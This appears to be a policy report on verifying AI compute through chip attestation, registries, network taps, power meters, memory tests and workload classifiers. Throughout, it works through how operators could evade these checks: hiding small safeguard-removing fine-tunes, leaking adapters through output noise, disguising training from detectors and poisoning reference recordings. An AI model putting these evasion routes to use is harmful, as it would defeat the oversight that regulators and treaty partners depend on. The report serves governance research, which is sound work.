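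Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving the legal supply chain, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

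That wide interval is fair. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases also make up most of the alleged total. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, but they explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, according to press reports, but NVIDIA found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. That does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China.

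Other evidence makes large-scale smuggling hard to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these figures unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

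Inspections by the seller do not guarantee against diversion. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large that NVIDIA sent staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still lists those chips among the allegedly diverted.

### How little a fine-tune needs

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token: two to run the model and four to calculate the corrections. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about

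6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

An A100 can perform up to 312 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the job takes

4.2 × 10^18 ÷ (0.4 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 33,700 seconds

or a little over nine hours of one chip's time. In practice it needs several chips, because the weights alone take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision and an A100 has at most 80 GB of memory. Training only an adapter would fit on one eight-GPU server, which could finish in just over an hour. Retraining every weight with a common optimiser takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 TB, so it would need two servers.

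*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is about 2.4 million times the compute used for this fine-tune. Reaching it would take 10,000 A100s three months at the same speed. An operator would struggle to hide that many chips, but could run the fine-tune on almost any neglected server.

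A larger model raises the requirement only modestly. Training an adapter for a model with a trillion weights on the same data would take 134 A100-hours, and holding the model at 16-bit precision would take at least 25 A100s. Four servers could finish the training in under five hours.

Even very high coverage would therefore leave enough hardware unattested. If attestation covered 99.99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 0.01% would be 2,000 H100s, or 250 eight-GPU servers.

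Running the altered model for the public takes about two operations per weight for each token read or produced, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token for a 70-billion-weight model. The table assumes that the chips reach 20% of their peak speed.

| Who uses the altered model | Tokens per day | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 10,000 tokens each | 1 million | 2, to hold the weights |
| 1,000 AI agents, 5 million tokens each | 5 billion | About 130 |
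| 5 million people, 10,000 tokens each | 50 billion | About 1,300 |

A service for 5 million people performs as many operations each day as 1,700 of the original fine-tunes, and it has to keep running. It would need more chips to handle peak hours. A verifier that has accounted for nearly all the large data centres would have a reasonable chance of noticing such a service, but almost no chance of finding 100 people who share one server. Those people might be the executives or officials whom the rules most need to restrain.

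### What could close the gaps

The times in this table are rough. Those for confidential mode and a registry are judgements, and the others draw on published estimates.

| Remedy | Chips it could cover | Time | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on confidential mode | NVIDIA chips from the H100 onwards in known data centres | Months, if the host processors support it | Stolen keys and, on Hopper chips, unencrypted links between GPUs |
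| Registry | New chips and those of the largest owners | About a year | Smuggled chips, gaming cards and what any chip is running |
| Retrofits | A100s, TPUs and Trainium chips in known data centres | 2 to 4 years | Chips that the operator leaves unconnected |
| Retirement | A100s first, then chips sold up to 2025 | Mostly by 2029 for A100s, and by 2031 for the rest | Chips that owners resell or keep |
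| Replacement | Any declared chip | Several years | Undeclared chips |

A registry needs no new technology. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that records chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for any that are unrecorded. It could start with the sales records of a few chip makers and the five companies that own 71% of the computing power. The Megaspeed case shows the value and limits of a registry. Comparing imports with the chips on site revealed that thousands might be missing, but not where they had gone.

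For older chips, Dhar and colleagues designed a security controller, a small hardware device that supplies the protections an accelerator lacks:

1. A program starts inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, which encrypts everything it sends out.
2. The controller sits between that processor and the older accelerators, and handles encryption and attestation on their behalf.
3. It allows each customer to reach only the accelerators assigned to that customer.
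4. A physical barrier stops anyone from wiring the accelerators together behind the controller's back.

The controller slowed AI, database and storage tests by 1.5% to 5% on average. An earlier design called HETEE, which passed all data through its controller, more than halved the speed of one image-recognition model. Dhar and colleagues calculate that one controller could serve 2,236 accelerators running image recognition. Training a language model moves far more data between chips, so one controller could probably serve far fewer accelerators doing that.

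The design protects cloud customers from a hostile host, even one with physical access. It assumes that the chipmakers are honest and does not cover hardware Trojans or side channels. A verifier would also need a program in the processor's TEE to hash the weights, and TEE.fail shows how an owner can defeat such a TEE. Baker and colleagues also describe separate monitoring devices, which engineers could design for security and in some cases add to existing chips.

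Retirement would reduce the share of older chips without any intervention. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, and its figures for NVIDIA suggest that a generation falls below half of total computing power about four years after launch. Growth in new capacity would also reduce the share. Sales in 2025 were about 10 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that new capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, the total would reach about 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 108 million a year later. The 8 million that could not attest in 2025 would then fall from 40% of the total to 7%, even if every chip stayed in use.

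That would help a verifier looking for large training runs, if new chips can attest, which recent TPUs cannot. It would do little about fine-tuning, because eight A100s that are no longer worth their electricity to a cloud company can still fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model in an afternoon. Owners may also sell retired chips to buyers whom nobody tracks, so a registry would have to follow each chip until someone destroyed it.

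Replacement would be faster if governments or companies were willing to pay. Baker and colleagues warn that flaws in the chips' security features could require replacing millions of them. They give the example of 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each, or $120 billion. Replacing only the computing power that cannot attest would cost about the same. It would take 3.2 million Blackwell GPUs to supply 8 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's estimate of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, they would cost $106 billion to $134 billion, excluding most networking and installation. That sum is large but not unthinkable, since NVIDIA's data-centre business took in $131 billion in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year.

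But with today's Blackwell GPUs, the verifier would still rely on the same vulnerable host processors. Requiring more secure chips everywhere would mean replacing all 20 million H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $300 billion at Blackwell prices, and the more secure chips do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop reliable on-chip metering and four more years to deploy it widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. It warns that such a requirement is enforceable because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, and that this concentration may not last much longer than that.

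Replacing accelerators would be hardest in China. It is unlikely to give up Huawei's chips for American ones, and US export controls restrict which American chips it could buy. Huawei and Cambricon would have to build the security features themselves, with enough foreign observation for other governments to trust the keys. China would also have to admit to having the smuggled chips before they could be replaced.

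## Finding unrecorded work from outside the chip

Accurate certificates cannot show that a developer's chips did no other work. A developer with 10,000 chips could accurately record what 9,992 of them do and use the other eight, which fit in a single server, to remove a model's safeguards. Certificate counters and expiring licences could reveal the unrecorded work, but only on chips that have these features and whose security hasn't been broken. A verifier who doesn't trust the chip needs evidence from outside it, such as the data on its cables and the current in its power supply.

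### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, for instance by splitting off some of the light in an optical fibre. Baker and colleagues propose taps on the links between accelerators, which carry pieces of the weights and intermediate results from chip to chip. A verifier could compare this traffic with what the declared job should produce. But they still list it as an unsolved problem how to conclude from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

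The volume of data is another obstacle. Each H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, so the traffic among 10,000 of them could reach

10,000 × 900 × 10^9 = 9 × 10^15 bytes a second

or about 780 exabytes a day. No verifier could store that, so the taps would have to record a random sample or keep only hashes. Sampling suits a large training run, which repeats the same exchanges for weeks. It is much less use against a fine-tune that takes an hour on one server and may send nothing over the cables between servers. To catch that job, the verifier would need taps inside every server.

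Traffic is far lighter at the edge of the data centre, where Cankaya and colleagues would put a gateway that handles everything going in or out:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the operator and verifier generate together.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals very little.
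3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a fibre that the operator can also monitor.
4. The operator stores the contents. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that a declared job produced it.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, not to stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested it on real hardware, and they expect some information to leak. Because a model's answers vary slightly from run to run, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 8 MB adapter from the earlier example would take

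8 × 8 ÷ 40 = 1.6 seconds

At the same output per GPU, even one eight-GPU server could leak the adapter in about 11 hours. Exactly reproducible inference would close most of this channel. But the operator could instead leave the adapter inside and send it questions, and the verifier would have to pick some of its answers to replay to catch this.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a machine's electricity use limits how much it can have computed. The limit is loose because the operator controls how much energy each operation takes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured 19.5 picojoules per operation on an NVIDIA A100 for 32-bit arithmetic with the most demanding numbers, but only 0.79 for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros. An operator can therefore run its declared work using little energy, let the verifier assume that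 it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

They calculate β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format. Two limits apply, and β is the smaller:

energy limit = h × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ energy per hidden operation + allowance for idle power

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

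Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs. For declared 16-bit work, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Hidden 8-bit work took 0.51 and ran twice as fast, and uncertainty about idle power adds 0.26. The worst case comes when declared work uses 42% of capacity:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

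(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

A verifier with only a power meter could not rule out hidden 8-bit work exceeding the machine's entire 16-bit capacity. Real schedules may never reach that worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues built one that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. When they gave the verifier every extra capability they considered, such as re-running the declared work under known conditions, the worst case (β) fell to 0.059. They measured A100s using the chip's own energy counter, so an outside meter on a large cluster might do better or worse.

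### Filling the memory with known data

A verifier can also test whether a machine is holding weights that the operator has not declared:

1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the machine's memory.
2. It then sends a nonce and asks for a hash of the nonce together with the whole memory.
3. The machine has to answer within a time limit.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that kept a hidden model would have to discard some of the data and could not calculate the right hash. Filling the 640 GB of GPU memory in an eight-GPU H100 server would take about 51 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. If a chip is supposed to be idle, the verifier can leave the chip's memory full and repeat the test at random times.

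The time limit matters because the machine might fetch the missing data from somewhere else. For a 140 GB model, that would take 11 seconds over the same link, which the verifier would notice. An 8 MB adapter displaces only 8 MB of random data, which the machine could fetch in less than a millisecond. To catch the adapter, the verifier would have to disconnect the server or simultaneously fill every disk and memory the server can reach. Either would interrupt the operator's work, so the test is most practical between jobs.

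### Accounting for chip-hours

Outside measurements can also feed the chip-hour accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. Re-running a sample of jobs shows whether the declarations are accurate, and power meters help to estimate how much the chips were running. Taps and memory tests could confirm that supposedly idle chips were idle. What is left is the part that the operator has to explain:

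unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − idle time and repairs

For 10,000 chips over 30 days, the total is

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If the measurements are off by 2%, the operator can hide 144,000 chip-hours of work. The previous section's fine-tune of a 70-billion-weight model took one A100 a little over nine hours, so if the chips are A100s, the hidden hours would be enough for about 15,000 such fine-tunes. To detect a single one, the verifier would need measurements accurate to about one part in 770,000.

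An operator could gain more by exaggerating how long its declared work takes. Suppose it says its software reaches 40% of the chips' peak speed when it really reaches 45%. The declared work would finish early, leaving 11% of the time, or up to 800,000 chip-hours, for unrecorded work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed as another open problem.

By contrast, a training run of 10^24 operations at 40% of peak speed would take 2.2 million A100-hours, or 31% of the month's total. Hiding it within the 2% error would take an operator more than 15 months. But totals are of little use for checking a rule about what a model may do. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only total training operations, or the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

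### Telling training from inference

Accounting treats all chip-hours alike, but training leaves a distinctive pattern because the chip has to calculate corrections and update the weights. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers trained on signals such as power, network traffic and memory use from MIT's Supercloud identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result applies to cooperative users. The survey found no systematic test against people trying to disguise their work, but several studies published later in 2026 included such tests.

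Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report once a second. In 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they invented disguises for training and retrained the classifier on them. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. When they left a disguise out of the classifier's training data, it still caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs. It did worst when the attacker knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, catching only 43% to 87% of the disguised training.

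The classifier also labelled 3% of other work as training. If that rate applied to every job, an honest operator with 1,000 inference jobs a day would trigger about 30 false alarms. A more basic problem is that the readings come from the chip, so an operator who can forge them doesn't need to make training look like other work.

An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the traces when trained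 only on the other disguises. The fourth disguise mixed small adapter updates into long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects a brief dip in power during each weight update raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule specifically to catch this disguise.

In both studies, the hardest case to detect was an adapter trained slowly among ordinary requests, which is also a natural way to remove a model's safeguards. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. That would greatly delay a frontier training run, but even a 69% reduction would only lengthen a nine-hour fine-tune to about 30 hours.

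### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A verifier can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, instead of learning what training looks like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed doing this by recording a chip's power draw during approved work. It warned that many simpler tests could be fooled, for example by running training 20% slower.

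Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a model of 168 million weights. The detector learned only from idle time and inference. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

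These are the best detection results so far, but the operator in the test did not adapt its disguises to the detector, and none of the disguises used the slow adapter training that defeated the earlier classifiers. The reference recordings are also easy to corrupt, because they have to come from the operator's own chip. The alarm threshold depended on 340 five-second recordings, and adding 18 recordings of training to them was enough to hide the least conspicuous disguise completely, with no sign of a problem in the detector's output. Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to witness the recordings and to test the detector later with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

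Putting probes on every GPU would be a large undertaking, and one alternative is to meter the whole building's power. Chips in a large training run compute and communicate in step, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this pattern and tracked it with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Its program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of those periods, but the program still detected 87% of the runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% more computing to train a model equally well.

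The main training run used 90% of the power for AI work in that simulation. Eight chips out of 10,000 would use less than 0.1%. Permitted and forbidden fine-tuning produce similar patterns of power use, so the meter would not help a verifier tell them apart.

An operator can also split training between sites. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses 95% of its computing power, on monitored chips, to generate a model's attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning, and the other 5%, in hidden data centres, to calculate the weight updates. A classifier would correctly classify the work on the monitored chips as inference. The developer would have to keep sending new weights back to those chips. Limits on incoming data could slow this, but an 8 MB adapter would be easy to send.

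None of these methods can recognise what a model is being trained to do. The customer-service adapter and the safeguard-removing one from the earlier example would need the same operations if the developer trained both on the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari chose readings that reveal nothing about the weights or training data, to protect the operator's secrets. Kimpson's detector even flagged a run that discarded every weight update and so left the model unchanged. An alarm can lead inspectors to a particular server, but they would then need the earlier checks on data, weights or behaviour.

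## What experts and governments make of feasibility and abuse

Nobody has yet tried to certify a country's AI work using signed reports from its chips, so predictions about whether it would succeed rest on expert judgement. The two broadest studies agree that the hardware is not ready to verify a hostile state's AI work, but they draw on many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

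### Two studies with overlapping sources

For their RAND study, Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They found six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large AI projects. One uses features built into the chips, including attestation. Two use devices outside the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the three technical approaches until research makes substantial progress.

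Eighteen interviews can reveal problems that a small team would miss, but they cannot show what share of experts expect attestation to work. Fine-tuning a model on one server is outside the study's scope, so its cautious optimism does not apply to that case.

For *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari sorted published proposals into 20 mechanisms and rated each one himself on a four-step scale, without interviewing anyone. He adapted the scale from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a system in use. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view.

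| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites in person | Currently deployable | 7–9 |
| Remote attestation built on today's commercial TEEs | Near-term | 4–6 |
| Attestation of AI workloads, strong enough for oversight | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Proof of how an operator trained a model | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative | 1 |

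Ansari considers workload attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation and voluntary commitments by companies, but he thinks it applies to a treaty only with caveats.

There is evidence for both raising and lowering his rating for workload attestation. He gave the lack of protection across several GPUs as the main limitation, but two months later Asad and Grunseid published measurements of that protection on eight Blackwell GPUs. His references also include nothing on TEE.fail, which researchers had disclosed the previous October. Multi-GPU protection helps a regulator that trusts the people who guard the data centre, but TEE.fail is a problem for a verifier that suspects them.

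Ansari does not cite the RAND study, but he cites earlier work by four of its five authors, and some of his verdicts rely on it. For example, he cites Heim and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that detailed checks of a workload inside a TEE were not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. He also cites a 2026 study of AI auditing in which Brundage and colleagues put hardware attestation in the highest of four levels of assurance and said that level was not yet feasible. Heim and Brundage both co-wrote the RAND study, so Ansari's study and RAND's should not count as independent opinions.

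### How long it would take

The earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years for deployment, comes from a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for a flexHEG built into the accelerator, but the two estimates aren't independent because Aarne worked on both.

Ansari compares this estimate with the date when a few firms may no longer dominate chipmaking. He puts that date at about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. If development began in January 2027, the new chips would be widespread by

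fastest case: January 2027 + 1.5 years + 4 years = mid-2032

slowest case: January 2027 + 4 years + 4 years = January 2035

Both cases meet the optimistic date, but even the faster one only just meets the pessimistic date. The dates are rough estimates because nobody knows how soon China will make competitive chips in large numbers.

Research money is probably not the main obstacle. In an essay for the think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple, who helped write the flexHEG proposal, ask for a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. It would produce a prototype at readiness level 5 or 6, the upper part of Ansari's "near-term" band. Chip companies would then have to finish the design and put it into their products, so the four years of deployment would come after the programme.

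### Checks that keep secrets, and freer exports

Ammann and Dalrymple compare AI to the used-car market before the odometer. Sellers knew a car's mileage but buyers did not, so buyers hesitated even over good cars. An AI developer today may have to hand its model to an outside evaluator to prove anything about it. Even then, the evaluator cannot be sure the developer left the model unchanged after the test. Hardware that ran the test itself could reveal only the result, not the model, as in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues.

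Supporters also expect attestation to permit freer trade. If it could show how buyers used their chips, a government would have less reason to ban sales to whole countries. Baker and colleagues point out that US controls cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless buyers along with military ones. Similarly, according to the introduced text of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on smuggling, better detection could allow more flexible controls and "larger shipments" to partner countries (ETO, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025).

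Congress's actions so far give little support to this prediction about politicians. In December 2026, Congress was preparing to ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China outright. The argument may hold better for countries that Washington considers friendly but fears could be used as smuggling routes.

### Fears of abuse and the replies to them

A system that lets officials check what chips are doing could also let them spy on the chips' users. Ansari cites earlier work warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registries. Aarne and Petrie reply that flexHEG would allow only deliberate checks, and that users would always know what a check covered and could refuse it, for instance if the demand was illegal. Aarne and Petrie would also keep the enforcement features off personal devices.

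The right to refuse gives an operator little protection if refusing means losing its licence, or if everyone treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues suggest for treaties. A company would need a court that could strike down an improper demand before any penalty took effect.

Remote shut-off raises a stronger objection, because whoever renews an expiring licence can also stop the chip. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives that power to the few countries that produce chips, above all the United States. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. With five such states, all five would have to refuse before a chip stopped working, but one friendly government could keep a violator's chips running indefinitely. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop everyone else's chips. Requiring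 a number in between would give up some protection against abuse in exchange for some power to enforce.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes reducing a chip's capability when it misses a check-in, instead of shutting it down, and letting owners renew licences offline. The exemption for small clusters discussed earlier would go further, but it would leave the removal of safeguards unchecked.

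Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned about countries that make no chips. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China about 15%. Gomes therefore wants regional bodies, under organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur, to run the attestation checks. That would give poorer countries a say in judging the reports, but the reports would still depend on keys from American chip makers.

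Open designs, the usual answer to that problem, may not solve it. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two public American encryption standards, and a physical enclosure would be harder to judge than a cipher. They therefore suggest that rival states design the parts together and justify every choice to each other. If the states cannot cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. In their example, this raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But either bloc could then lock the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

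The last fear is that the system strengthens whoever holds the approval keys. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which every state has to sign any change to the rules on the chips. One state secretly finds a way to defeat the rules, then refuses to sign the repair, so only the other states remain bound. They think this possibility alone might make automatically enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. An agreement limited to verification gives nobody a new power to restrict others, and if one side cheats, the other can respond at once.

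They also calculate when two rivals would keep to an agreement. A simplified version sets the present balance of power at 1 and counts both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5, that the first side to break the agreement wins 75% of the time, and that a renewed race ends in catastrophe with probability c. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay if

(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5 < 1, which means c > 11%

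In Aarne and Petrie's model, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 10%. This threshold depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning were worth 3 instead of 1.5, the threshold would be 56%.

### When the government runs the model

In most proposals, a company runs the models and a government enforces the rules. But a government may also run models itself, or direct a company that does, while its own officials enforce the rules. Even a perfectly accurate attestation is useless in that case if the only people who receive it want the violation to continue.

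The table sets out who could hold an operator to account in different situations. It describes possible arrangements, few of which exist today.

| Who runs the model | Who could demand a report | Who would read it | What could follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company under national rules | The regulator | The regulator or an approved auditor | A fine, a blocked release or a lapsed licence |
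| A government under its own rules | A court, a legislature or an auditor with power over the executive | The same body, if secrecy laws allow | A court order or a cut in funding |
| A government under a treaty | The other parties | Inspectors from several states | A presumption of violation, then the end of the agreement |
| A government with no treaty | Nobody outside the government | Its own officials | Nothing |

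The second row is the hardest to get right. A president could tell a ministry not to ask for reports, or not to act on them. A partial remedy would be to send every report to several bodies at once, such as the regulator, a court and a committee of the legislature. No single official could then suppress a bad report, and each body would notice if the reports stopped. These bodies would still need the power to make the executive answer, and a government that can compel the chip's maker could send them all the same forged report.

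Staff inside the project may be a better check in that case. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and they also look at ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by the state. With attestation, an employee who knows the hash of the approved model could show that a machine was running something else.

A treaty lets someone outside the government's control demand attestation. But states will probably want exemptions for military sites, and a government could move an unsafe model to one of them and refuse inspection without breaking any rule.

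### Laws and bills up to December 2026

American proposals on chip security address where a chip is rather than what it runs. The main one, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them illegally. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

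The mechanism need not be inside the chip. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, "legal attestations" and location trackers as possible mechanisms. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement, not a report signed by hardware. CBO expects the work to cost $12 million up to 2031 and need ten more officials, a small staff for a worldwide trade in chips.

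Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's text extends the original deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year after the Act becomes law. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years, and the text now lets the Commerce Department decide whether to require them at all. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, instead of surprise visits.

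The most developed form of tracking uses timed messages. A server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most

300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away

Like attestation, this depends on the chip's key staying secret. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, judges such a system workable at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) also warns that the system has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and send inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

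The industry has sent conflicting messages about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could track chips. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA opposes mandatory tracking but has built software that gives operators a rough location for their Blackwell GPUs. Foster earlier told Reuters that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

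China objected to such features before any law required them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Feedbagel's news summary *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines Senate testimony request from Sen. Warren* reports that NVIDIA's chief security officer publicly rejected demands for backdoors and kill switches. If China is this suspicious of location checks, it would probably object more strongly to a chip that reported which model it was running and whose root key an American company held.

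By early December 2026 Congress was close to adding chip measures to its annual defence bill. In November, Newsroom America had listed the Chip Security Act as one of three candidates for inclusion. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main measure as the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The final text was due within days.

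*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three other bills that concern the models themselves. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities, or the inputs to development, may grow |
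| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement in any of the three for chips to certify weights or workloads. Attestation would suit the SAFE AI Act best, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and would then need to know that the company was running the model they had tested. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

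As of early December 2026, no law appears to require anyone to attest a model's weights or an accelerator's workload. Ansari found in April that rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain relied on companies to report their own use of computing power, with no independent technical check. The White House had already revoked the American reporting order in January 2025. He advises governments to fund the missing research before they legislate, since an unenforceable rule would damage their credibility.

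Auditors may ask for attestation before any law requires it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A developer could agree to give its auditor signed reports from its machines, but the auditor would depend on that agreement to get them.
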